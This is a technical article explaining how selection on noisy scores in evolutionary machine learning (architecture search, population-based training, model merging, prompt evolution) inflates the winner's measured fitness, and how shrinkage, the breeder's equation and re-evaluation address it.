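# The winner's curse in evolutionary machine learning: how selection on noisy scores favors lucky candidates

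## How evolutionary machine learning selects candidates, and why its scores are noisy

Evolutionary machine learning methods search for good models, or designs for models, by producing many candidates, scoring each one on data, and building the next round from the best scorers. The scores contain error, so the best scorer is usually partly lucky and its score tends to overstate how good it is. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse.

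An evolutionary search might train two neural network architectures once each, when both would average 93% accuracy over many trainings. One scores 93.5% and the other 92.5%. The search makes the higher scorer the parent of the next generation, which inherits its design, although training both again could just as easily have reversed the order.

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) evolved image classifiers at Google Brain and reported that noise in the accuracy scores had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If two equally accurate architectures each have an independent error of that size, their scores differ by at least a point nearly half the time.

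### The evolutionary loop

A candidate is anything the search scores and may select: an architecture, a set of hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that are not learned in training), a trained model, a merge of several models, or a prompt. The candidates held at one time form the population. In each round, the search picks parents from the population, copies them with random changes called mutations, trains or assembles the copies, scores them, and chooses which candidates to keep.

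Real and colleagues' search kept a population of 100 trained networks, starting with random architectures. Each cycle drew 25 of them at random and took the most accurate as the parent. A mutation then made one small change to the parent's architecture, such as swapping a convolution for a pooling operation or rerouting a connection. The search trained this child from scratch for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) and scored it once, on 5,000 images withheld from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. These images were the selection set, the finite set of examples whose scores decide which candidates survive. The child then replaced the oldest member of the population, and the cycle repeated until the search had trained 20,000 networks.

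Tournament selection picks the best candidate from a small random sample. A larger sample increases the selection pressure, making the search greedier, while a sample of one reduces it to a form of random search. Truncation selection ranks the whole population and lets only a top fraction reproduce. Many searches add elitism, which keeps the best candidate so far, the incumbent, unchanged from round to round until a newcomer outscores it.

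Architecture search evolves the design of a network and normally has to train each candidate before scoring it. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training, which selects among models while they are still training. It trains 10 to 80 models in parallel and periodically replaces a weak model's weights and hyperparameters with those of a stronger one, making small random changes to the hyperparameters. One version uses truncation selection, with the bottom 20% copying from the top 20%.

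Model merging combines the weights of existing models, in the simplest case as a weighted average. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the mixing weights for each layer. The search can score a merged model without training it, so each candidate takes far less compute than in architecture search. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a ready-made software library for this kind of search.

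In prompt evolution, the candidate is a text and a language model writes the mutations. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, showed a model its current instruction and four examples it had got wrong, then had it write four new versions of the instruction. Their basic loop keeps the best-scoring new version if it beats the current instruction, which amounts to elitism with a population of one.

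### True fitness and measured fitness

True fitness is a candidate's expected performance over all the randomness in its training and scoring. Measured fitness is the score the search observes. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, model measured fitness as true fitness plus a random error that averages zero. Ideally a search would use true fitness, but it has access only to measured fitness.

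For an architecture that the search trains once and scores once, the error has three parts:

measured fitness = true fitness + training luck + item luck + scoring noise

Training luck is the gap between a trained network's real accuracy and the average for its architecture. Item luck is the gap between the network's accuracy on the selection set and its accuracy on all possible examples. Scoring noise is the variation in the network's score when the same test is repeated. Separating these parts is useful because a different kind of repetition reduces each one.

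Scoring noise changes each time a candidate is scored. A game-playing agent may meet easy starting positions in one batch of episodes and hard ones in the next, and Jaderberg and colleagues ranked their agents on only the last ten episodes. Language models add noise too, because they sample their answers. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 software repair tasks. One agent's score averaged 31.4% and ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. In each set-up they tried, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points.

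Scores still varied when the sampling temperature was set to zero, which should make the model always choose its most probable next word. Another agent ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting. Rounding and batching in the software that runs the model occasionally change a word, and a changed word early in a long task can lead the agent to take a different course of action. Jin and Branke note that averaging k scores of the same candidate divides the standard deviation of this noise by √k.

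Measuring training luck requires a new training run. The random seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training data, so two seeds can produce different networks from the same instructions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek and repeated the run, changing only the seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions. The largest difference they had measured between training recipes was 6.3 points, less than the 7.7-point difference between seeds.

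Their models decoded at temperature zero, which probably left some noise in the scores, judging by the coding agents. That noise is unlikely to explain the low run, because the model from that run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two models, and did much worse on logic. Three runs are too few to say how often a drop like this happens.

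Item luck persists until the examples change. Suppose a classifier is poor at recognizing frogs from behind and the selection set happens to contain few such pictures. Its score will be too high, and scoring it again on the same pictures will give the same wrong result. Jin and Branke describe an error with this property in searches that replace a fitness function with an approximation that takes less computation. Resampling cannot reduce the error because it is built into the approximation.

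### How large the sampling error is

For accuracy, the size of the error from a finite set of examples follows from a short formula. If a model answers a fraction p of all possible examples correctly and the selection set holds n of them, drawn at random, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.42 points on 5,000 images. On 16 items it is 7.5 points, so a prompt whose true accuracy is 90% will often score 81% or 100%. Hu and Tang studied loops with selection sets of 16 to 256 items, and at this accuracy the standard error is still 1.9 points with 256 items.

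The formula assumes that mistakes on different examples are independent. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) tested the formula on three classification tasks by repeatedly resampling the data, retraining and measuring the spread in scores, and found a reasonable match. Resampling the data affected scores more than anything else did, and changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. In the Greek fine-tuning runs, however, changing the seed moved the score about twice as far as the usual sampling error bar, so neither source of noise is always larger.

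When a model samples its answers, the formula covers both item luck and scoring noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them into data noise and prediction noise, and shows that their variances add up to the total. For the coding agent that averaged 31.4% on 500 tasks, the formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. The ten repeat runs had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so scoring noise made up about a quarter of the variance and item luck the rest. This share varies considerably between agents, and ten runs give only a rough estimate of it.

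A search depends more on the order of its candidates than on any single score, and scoring them all on the same selection set makes that order more reliable. Easy examples raise every candidate's measured fitness but do not change which one ranks first. The same questions also tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the item luck cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Wang compared pairs of language models in this way and found that scoring noise usually contributes more to the difference between two models than item luck does.

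The remaining noise can still be larger than a small improvement. In Hu and Tang's prompt loops, the per-item difference in score between a rewritten instruction and the current one had a variance of roughly 0.03 to 0.2. The standard error of the measured gain is therefore 4 to 11 points on 16 items and 1 to 3 points on 256 items.

### Lucky seeds and lucky examples

Retraining a network with a new seed also changes which images it gets wrong, so its score on a fixed selection set can change even if its accuracy on fresh images does not. A spread in scores between seeds is therefore weak evidence that some of the trained networks are really better.

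Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different random seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. With longer training, gaps of half a percentage point between seeds were still common. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested that idea directly. He trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks with the same training procedure, split the test images into two halves of 5,000, and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. After 64 epochs of training, they hardly did. The top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other by 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.149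 points, close to the 0.145 expected if each network's mistakes were independent from image to image. Jordan estimated that the variance in real accuracy was a twentieth of the variance in the test scores. Picard had no second set of images to check against, so Jordan's result is more reliable for fully trained image classifiers.

After only 4 epochs of training, however, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, whereas independent mistakes would have given 0.22, and a network that did well on one half of the images tended to do well on the other. Some excess remained at 16 epochs. Architecture searches keep training short to save computing, and the 25 epochs that Real and colleagues used fall between Jordan's 16 and 64. The networks and training schedules differ, so the comparison is loose, but the one-point noise in that search could well include some real differences in quality between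 networks trained from different seeds.

### Selecting a recipe or a trained model

Training luck counts as an error if the search delivers a recipe, which is a reusable set of instructions for producing a model, such as an architecture and its hyperparameters. Anyone who uses the recipe will train it again from a new seed, so the luck of the winning run will be lost. If the search delivers a trained model instead, the luck is not an error, because the model is deployed with the same weights and keeps the effect of its seed.

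Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two products to illustrate the difference between choosing a classifier and choosing a learning algorithm. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds one finished classifier into it, so it wants the most accurate classifier it can find. A company that sells a junk-mail filter that keeps learning from each customer's mail has to choose a learning algorithm, because each customer will have a different classifier. Dietterich argues that comparing algorithms fairly requires running each one several times.

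Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *The MultiBERTs*, a release of 25 copies of the language model BERT trained from different seeds. They call the trained model an artifact and the recipe a procedure, and they summarize a procedure by its expected performance over both seeds and test examples. That average is the recipe's true fitness. A trained model's seed is already fixed, so its true fitness is its expected performance on new examples. If a recipe averages 90% and one run yields a network whose real accuracy is 91%, anyone deploying that network gains the extra point, but using its accuracy as an estimate of the recipe's average would overrate the recipe by one point.

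Real and colleagues searched for architectures. When the search ended, they enlarged the best 20 and trained them from scratch for 600 epochs, so they kept none of the weights with which those architectures had won tournaments. Population-based training returns a trained model, weights included. Evolutionary merging also returns a finished model, and merging the same fixed models again in the same proportions gives the same result. An evolved prompt runs on a model whose weights do not change, so there is no training run to repeat with different luck.

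Item luck and scoring noise are errors in all these cases. They limit what a search for a trained model can gain from trying many seeds, because the search selects networks only by their scores on the selection set. For the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, Jordan found that picking the best of many runs would barely improve performance on new images. Repeated fine-tuning of the larger version of BERT produced models that truly differed in quality, so keeping the best run can help. With the smaller version, keeping the best run would mostly have selected for luck on the validation examples.

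## What the winner's curse is and how large it gets

Score inflation is the chosen candidate's measured fitness minus its true fitness, and the winner's curse is that this difference tends to be positive. This can happen even when the test is fair to every candidate, because a lucky error makes a candidate more likely to come first.

### Oil leases, hiring and decision analysis

The idea of the winner's curse comes from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned the industry less than a local credit union would have paid. Companies base their bids on estimates of how much oil lies under a tract, and these estimates differ enormously. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) recounts that the winning bids in a 1969 sale in Alaska totaled $900 million, while the second-highest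 bids totaled only $370 million. If a tract is worth about the same to every company, the highest bidder tends to be the one that has overestimated its value most. The engineers thought a bidder might feel fine after beating two or three rivals but should feel ill after beating 50.

Thaler distinguishes two versions of the curse. In one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the winner estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still make a profit. Only the milder version applies to evolutionary search, because the search does not place bids.

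Economists have disagreed about whether the oil companies lost money. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 Gulf leases and calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau made different assumptions about oil prices and interest rates and found profits, although 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. The effect is easier to see in a classroom experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson, who held 48 auctions among business students, each for a jar of coins or other small objects worth $8. The students' average guess of a jar's value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

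Later work extended the idea beyond auctions. In 1984 Harrison and March described "postdecision surprise", the tendency of outcomes to fall short of expectations when people choose among many uncertain options. Thaler argues that a university department that interviews more people will hire a better professor but is also more likely to be disappointed.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect in decision analysis. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, notes that this problem is mathematically similar to the bidders' problem.

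### How it differs from overfitting and survivorship bias

Ordinary overfitting happens during training, when a network adjusts its weights to fit chance patterns in its training examples and becomes more accurate on them than on new ones. The winner's curse can occur without any change to the weights. If a search scores 16 trained networks on images that none of them has seen, each score is an unbiased estimate of that network's accuracy, but the highest score is still biased upward. The highest score would also be biased upward if the 16 candidates were exact copies of one game-playing agent and their scores were noisy.

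In a small example, the blog post *Oops and Optimality* tunes a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on credit card fraud data by trying a list of values for one setting and keeping the best scorer. Each score came from cross-validation, which tests a model on data withheld from its training. The best accuracy rose from 97.35% with 5 values to 97.42% with 100. But the five best of those 100 values were 0.8, 7.8, 5.1, 9.8 and 0.1, scattered across a range of 0.1 to 10. If the setting mattered, good values would probably lie close together. The longer list seems mostly to have offered more chances of a lucky score, although the post did not check the winner on fresh data.

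Some researchers call this problem overfitting, as Cawley and Talbot did in 2010 when they wrote of "over-fitting in model selection". However, its remedies differ from those for overfitting to the training data. More training data can stop a network from memorizing its examples, but it does not enlarge the selection set.

The winner's curse differs from survivorship bias, which comes from missing records. A study of investment funds that omits the ones that closed will overestimate how well funds perform in general. Judging a type of mutation only by the mutants still in an evolutionary search's population would be the same mistake. Those mutants would be better than average even if every score were exact, because the search has removed the bad ones. The winner's curse arises only when scores are noisy, and it remains even when the search logs every candidate.

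### The Gaussian model

In the simplest model, the size of the inflation depends only on the standard deviation of true fitness among the candidates (s), the standard deviation of the error in their scores (e), and the number of candidates (K). The model assumes that true fitness and error are both normally distributed, that the errors are independent of one another and of true fitness, and that every candidate's score is equally noisy. Hu and Tang start from a version of this model in their analysis of prompt loops.

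Training luck is part of e in a search for a recipe and part of s in a search for a trained model.

Since true fitness and error are independent, their variances add, and measured fitness has a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The highest of K draws from a bell curve lies some number of standard deviations above the mean, on average. This number is written κ_K. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three (Smith and Winkler's figure), 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is therefore

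measured lead = κ_K × √(s² + e²)

The next step is to work out how much of this lead is real. The covariance between measured and true fitness is s², because the error is unrelated to true fitness. Dividing it by the variance of measured fitness gives the slope of the line that best predicts true fitness from the score:

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

This slope is the reliability, the share of the variance in measured fitness that comes from true differences between candidates. If h² is 0.5, a candidate that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better than average. With normal distributions the line is accurate at every score, including the highest. The search picks the winner by its score alone, so the fact that it won adds no information about its true fitness beyond what the score already gives. The winner's expected lead therefore splits into two parts:

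true lead = h² × measured lead = κ_K × s² / √(s² + e²)

score inflation = (1 − h²) × measured lead = κ_K × e² / √(s² + e²)

Suppose 16 candidates have a true spread of one point and their scores have one point of noise. On average, the winner scores 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 points above the mean. The reliability is one half, so 1.25 points of that lead are real and the other 1.25 are inflation.

If the noise doubles to two points, the winner's measured lead grows to 3.9 points, but its true lead shrinks to 0.8.

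| True spread s | Noise e | Candidates K | Reliability h² | Measured lead | True lead | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 0.20 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Adding candidates increases the true lead and the inflation in the same proportion, so a bigger search finds better candidates but also overstates their quality by more. Both grow slowly, since going from 16 candidates to 1,000 multiplies κ_K by only 1.8. Textbooks often approximate κ_K by √(2 ln K), but Hu and Tang warn that this holds only for large K. For four candidates, the approximation gives 1.67, far above the correct value of 1.03.

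The last row of the table is a hypothetical case in which 20,000 equally good architectures are each scored once with one point of noise. The best scorer would appear about four points better than the mean. Training and scoring it again would, on average, erase that lead.

Real and colleagues' search was about as large and noisy, but its architectures differed in quality, and it chose parents from samples of 25 rather than from all 20,000 at once. In a sample of 25 identical networks, the best scorer would score about two points above average.

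In the formula, inflation grows with e and K and shrinks as s grows. The studies in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* found the same pattern in people. Students and managers were overoptimistic about the options they chose, and more so when the options were numerous, hard to judge or close together in true value. They overestimated their favorites even before choosing, so a wish to justify the decision afterward cannot fully explain their overoptimism.

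### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders had used the same relation for decades. They measure a trait, such as crop yield, and breed from the individuals that score highest. The selection differential S is the average of the selected parents minus the average of the whole population. The response R is the average of the offspring minus the average of the parents' whole generation. Jay Lush's breeder's equation connects them:

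R = h²S

For breeders, h² is the heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on. In an evolutionary search, S is the winner's measured lead. If the search copies the winner exactly, the copies have the winner's true fitness, so R is the winner's true lead, and the breeder's equation becomes the formula derived above. Mutating the copies then adds the mutations' average effect to R, which may be negative.

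*Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2020) distinguishes sexual breeding from selection among clones. Parents that reproduce sexually pass on only part of their genetic advantage, whereas clones keep all of it, so breeders use a broader measure of heritability, H², for clones. A search that copies whole designs works like selection among clones, so the reliability h² corresponds to the breeders' H².

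When a search keeps a top fraction instead of a single winner, the selection intensity replaces κ. Walsh gives it as 0.80 for keeping the top half, 1.40 for the top fifth and 2.06 for the top 5%. Some versions of population-based training copy from the top fifth. If true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of one point, the top fifth of a large population would score about 2.0 points above average but truly be only about 1.0 point better.

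Walsh stresses that strong selection can produce almost no response when heritability is low. In one of his exercises, heritability is 0.25 and a breeder keeps the top 5%. The selected parents average two standard deviations above the population mean, but their offspring average only half a standard deviation above it. At that rate, shifting the mean by five standard deviations takes ten generations.

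Breeders raise the reliability by growing copies of the same plant in several places and years and averaging the results. A search can likewise score each candidate several times. If the true spread is one point and the noise is two points, averaging four independent scores halves the noise. The candidate with the highest average out of 16 is then expected to be truly 1.25 points better than the average candidate. This takes 64 scores, whereas scoring each candidate once would take about 230 candidates to produce an equally good winner on average. The comparison applies only to errors that change with each repetition, which excludes item luck on a fixed selection set.

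### A biased estimate and a bad choice

As Gelman explains, the curse lies in expecting too much of the chosen option, and the choice itself may still be sensible. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the best estimate of each one's true fitness is the average score plus h² times the difference between its score and the average. This correction moves every candidate toward the average by the same proportion, so the order doesn't change and the top scorer is still the best choice.

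The top-scoring candidate may not be the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with different true values. When the true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the top scorer is the best option 73% of the time, and its estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. When they are two standard deviations apart, the top scorer is the best option 92% of the time, but its estimate is still too high by 0.21 on average. Smith and Winkler's original 2006 paper had put these overestimates at 0.22 and 0.05, because an error in the simulation made most of its overestimates too small.

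Choosing the top scorer can be a mistake when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a group of prompts has an average accuracy of 90%, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of three points. One prompt answers all 16 of its test items correctly, and another answers 93% of 256 items correctly. The standard errors are about 7.5 and 1.9 points, which makes the reliabilities roughly 0.14 and 0.72. Multiplying each prompt's lead over the average by its reliability gives an expected true lead of about 1.4 points for the first and about 2 for the second, so the lower scorer has the higher expected accuracy. A search that ranks raw scores from quick and thorough tests together will favor the candidates it has tested least.

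Candidates may also come from sources of different quality. If small edits leave a model unchanged on average while radical redesigns usually cost five points, a redesign deserves less confidence than an edit with the same score. With a spread of one point within each group and one point of noise, an edit that appears two points better than the original is probably one point better. A redesign with the same apparent gain is probably 1.5 points worse than the original.

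If most changes are harmful, a search that accepts every candidate that outscores the incumbent will accept many harmful changes that scored well by luck. Hu and Tang work out a simple case in which a single proposed change lowers true fitness by e and the error in its measured gain has mean zero and standard deviation e. The search accepts the change only when the error exceeds e, which happens about 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages 1.53e. If e is two points, accepted changes appear to gain about one point on average but actually lose two.

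The overstated gain is the measured improvement minus the true improvement, about three points in this example. A search that repeated this process with fresh test items in every round would measure a gain each time it accepted a candidate, while its models steadily got worse.

Testing more candidates makes this worse. If four equally harmful changes have independent errors, at least one appears to be an improvement in about half of the rounds. With 16 changes, this rises to about 94%. The real figures would be somewhat lower because the changes are all compared with the same incumbent and so share some of their error, but the risk still grows with the number of candidates.

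Hu and Tang also derive how large a measured gain should be before the search accepts it. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposed change and s the spread of these effects. If the errors are independent, the change is more likely to help than to hurt when its measured gain exceeds

−μ × e² / s²

If changes lose one point on average, with a spread of one point, the threshold for accepting a measured gain is one point when the noise is one point and four points when the noise is two. Accepting every positive gain is the right policy only if the average change is neutral (μ = 0).

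An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would require a gain of about 1.6 points in the first case and 3.3 in the second. The test is too strict in one case and too lenient in the other because it doesn't account for how often changes help. The formula does, but it applies to only one round at a time and requires estimates of μ and s that may not be available in a search.

### Shrinking the winner's score

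The usual correction for the winner's curse is shrinkage, which moves each score toward the average:

corrected score = average + h² × (score − average)

Multiplying the winner's measured lead of 2.5 points by a reliability of one half gives a corrected lead of 1.25 points. Animal breeders use this rule as the simplest case of a method called best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP). *Dynamical BLUP modeling of reaction norm evolution* shows that applying the rule to each individual leads back to the breeder's equation. A careful bidder in an auction makes a similar correction by bidding less than their estimate, because winning is a sign that the estimate was too high.

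The shrinkage formula does not include the number of candidates. The correction is proportional to the winner's lead over the average, so a winner that scores three points above average gets the same correction whether it beat ten rivals or a thousand, as long as the average, spread and noise are the same. Searching through more candidates still tends to increase the correction, because the winner's score tends to be further above average.

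Shrinkage requires an estimate of h², which can sometimes be calculated from the search's own records. Repeated scores or the variation between test items give an estimate of the noise variance e². Subtracting this from the variance of the candidates' scores gives an estimate of the true variance s². For example, if the scores have a variance of 2 and the noise has a variance of 1, the true variance is about 1 and the reliability h² is about one half.

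This estimate is unstable when there are few candidates. For 16 candidates with a true reliability of 0.5, if the measured variance is one standard error too low or too high, the estimated reliability would be about 0.2 or 0.6. With four candidates, an error of one standard error could make the estimated true variance negative. Pooling several generations gives a more stable estimate if the spread of true fitness has not changed during the search.

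More elaborate methods estimate the average, the spread and the individual values together. Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian version, and Gelman and two colleagues independently developed another for decision trees with many branches. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) presents a method fast enough for large production systems. In simulations and in tests at Meta, it reduced bias more than existing methods and gave more accurate uncertainty ranges. The advantage remained when the data seriously violated the model's assumptions.

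### Correlated candidates and heavy tails

Candidates in the same generation usually share some of their error, because the search scores them on the same examples and compares them with the same incumbent. This shared error cancels out of the winner's lead over the other candidates, so the formula for that lead should count only the error that differs between candidates.

Suppose the true spread is one point, the error variance is 1, and the candidates share half of that variance. The reliability of the differences between them is then 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, instead of the 0.5 it would be if they shared none. The best of 16 has a measured lead of 2.2 points over the average, of which 1.4 points are real, so shrinking its lead by half would be too much.

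The shared error still matters when the search compares the winner with the incumbent. If the incumbent did unusually badly on the selection set, every newcomer appears to be an improvement, and the mistake can't be detected from the scores within the generation. To correct for this, Hu and Tang shrink the generation's average separately. With the numbers above and 16 candidates, only about a tenth of any unexpected rise in the average should count as real, because a shared error is more plausible than 16 independent changes all being better than usual at once.

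The formula also assumes a bell curve. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, describes a population with two overlapping groups of genotypes, one better than the other. Adding environmental noise produces a trait whose distribution looks normal, and h² is exactly one half. But the share of the selected parents' advantage that reaches their offspring depends on how strict selection is, and is about 0.53 when the top half reproduces and 0.42 when only the top 2% does. Using a reliability measured over the whole population would therefore overestimate the very best scorers.

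Rare disasters cause a similar problem. Suppose the true scores of most mutants have a standard deviation of half a point, but one mutant in ten breaks down and loses ten points. These disasters raise the true variance to 9.25, so if the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the formula gives a reliability of 0.90. But only the mutants that still work compete for first place, and among them the reliability is 0.20. Shrinking by a factor of 0.90 would leave most of the winner's luck in its score. The Gaussian formula also overstated reliability for Hu and Tang's prompt rewrites, which included occasional disasters like these.

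Rare large improvements have the opposite effect. If most mutations barely change performance and a few improve it by ten points, a score ten points above average probably reflects a real gain. The Gaussian formula would treat that score as an extreme case of ordinary variation and subtract too much from the score of the best discovery in the search.

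## Stored scores, re-evaluation and the survival of lucky parents

An elitist search that scores each candidate only once compares every newcomer with the incumbent's stored score, so a score inflated by luck sets a higher standard for all later candidates.

Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 90%, its stored score is 92%, and the noise has a standard deviation of one point. A better newcomer, with a true accuracy of 91%, has only a 16% chance of beating the stored score. Rescoring the incumbent for each comparison would raise that chance to 76%, but it would also raise the chance for a worse newcomer, with a true accuracy of 89%, from about 0.1% to 24%.

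Without real improvements, luck inflates the stored score more and more. If every newcomer were an exact copy of the incumbent, for example, the stored score would be the highest score so far, and its inflation would rise with the number of scorings.

A search that replaces all its parents in every generation prevents a lucky parent from surviving on its stored score, because each score is used in only one round of selection. The parent's children still inherit its design. Removing candidates by age, as regularized evolution does, also limits how long a score can affect selection.

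Re-evaluation, or scoring a candidate again before relying on its score, helps only with errors that change from one scoring to the next. It doesn't correct item luck unless the examples change, or a recipe's training luck unless the search retrains the candidate.

### Overvalued parents in evolution strategies

The clearest early analysis of this effect concerns evolution strategies, which are evolutionary algorithms for candidates made of real numbers. The simplest, the (1+1)-ES, keeps a single parent and makes one child by adding a small random change to each of the parent's numbers. The child replaces the parent if it scores better. Hans-Georg Beyer had earlier analyzed a version that rescores the parent in every generation. In *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, Arnold and Beyer (2001) analyzed the version in which the parent keeps its first score, which they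 expected to be common in practice because it saves computation.

They found that the parent becomes systematically overvalued, because a parent with a lucky score tends to survive for many generations and a child with an unlucky score is rarely accepted. Their "degree of overvaluation" is the same quantity as the parent's score inflation. On a simple test problem, where fitness depends only on the distance from the best point, the average overvaluation settles at a positive level. The search then accepts fewer children and can go for long periods without any change.

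Despite this, the search that kept the parent's first score made more progress per generation. Arnold and Beyer explain that a small measured gain is often noise, and an overvalued parent keeps the search from accepting it. Rescoring the parent made the average step harmful for a wide range of mutation sizes when the noise was strong, but the average step was never harmful with a stored score. Under extreme noise, the search wanders at random if it rescores the parent and stands still if it keeps the stored score.

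The ideal overvaluation on this problem is above zero and matches the acceptance threshold that Hu and Tang derived for prompt loops, −μ × e² / s². In Arnold and Beyer's units, mutations of size σ make the average child worse by σ²/2, and the children's true fitness has a standard deviation of σ, so the threshold is e²/2. Since the parent and the child each have an error, e² is twice the variance of a single score's noise, which puts the ideal threshold one such variance above the parent's true fitness. Arnold and Beyer derive the same value differently. They also show that stored scores raise the threshold above this value, and suggest that rescoring the parent occasionally may be better than doing so always or never.

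Stored scores can also disrupt how an algorithm sets the size of its mutations. Many evolution strategies make mutations larger if more than a fifth of recent children succeeded, and smaller otherwise. When a parent's stored score is too high, few children beat it, so the rule shrinks the mutations, and smaller mutations can succeed even less often. In one run with 40 numbers per candidate and fairly strong noise, the mutation size collapsed toward zero, and the search made only two real improvements after step 500.

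The test problem is favorable in one respect, because Arnold and Beyer assumed that the noise shrinks in proportion to the differences between candidates as the search approaches the best point. When accuracy is measured on a fixed number of examples, however, the noise stays roughly the same size while the remaining improvements get smaller.

Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, ran two evolution strategies with constant noise on a similar ten-dimensional problem, 100 times at each of several noise levels. Early progress was the same at every level. Each search then stopped getting closer to the optimum, and it stopped earlier and farther away when the noise was stronger. Noise did little harm while the candidates were very different, but selection eventually became almost random.

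### More candidates or more repeats

Averaging repeated scores reduces the noise, but with a fixed budget, the search can then score fewer candidates. The previous section's Gaussian formula for the true lead shows how to balance the number of repeats against the number of candidates in a single round of selection.

The table gives the winner's expected true lead over the average candidate, in points, for several ways of dividing a budget of 64 scorings when the candidates' true scores have a spread of one point.

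| Candidates × scores each | Noise e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 | e = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 1 | 2.10 | 1.66 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| 32 × 2 | 1.95 | 1.69 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 16 × 4 | 1.71 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 4 × 16 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

With two points of noise, scoring 16 candidates four times each gives a better winner than scoring 64 candidates once. With one point of noise, the order reverses, although scoring 32 candidates twice does slightly better than either. Repeats are worth the extra evaluations when the noise is clearly larger than the true differences between candidates, and even then only up to a limit.

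Scoring each candidate several times also makes the winner's score more accurate. With one point of noise in each score, the best of 64 candidates scored once has a score inflated by 1.66 points on average. The best of 16 candidates scored four times each is almost as good, and its score is inflated by only about 0.4 points.

The table assumes that each scoring takes the same amount of compute and has an independent error. If training a network takes hours and testing it takes seconds, repeated tests add almost no compute, but they reduce only the scoring noise. Averaging out training luck requires retraining the network, and each repeat takes as much compute as a new candidate.

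Arnold and Beyer calculated how many times to score each child in their evolution strategy with stored scores. In their units, a noise level of 1 equals the true spread among children when the mutation size is 1. Scoring each child once is best until the noise reaches 1.44. Two scores are best up to 1.90, and ten scores are worthwhile only above 3.75. Stored scores already filter out many false gains, which may be why the search needs so few scores per child.

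Noise does most of its harm late in a search, so a fixed number of repeat evaluations wastes effort at the start. *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise* (Dinu, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to adjust the number during a run of CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that learns which directions to mutate in. The method estimates the noise and the smoothness of the problem, and from these calculates how many repeats should bring the most improvement.

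### A proof that re-evaluation can hurt

Theorists had mostly assumed that a search should rescore its parent. The usual reason, which Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024) give in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, is that if the parent's stored score is much too high, all its children look worse and the search may be stuck for a long time. But Antipov and Doerr (2025) proved in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* that on one standard problem, a simple search tolerates far more noise if it never rescores the parent.

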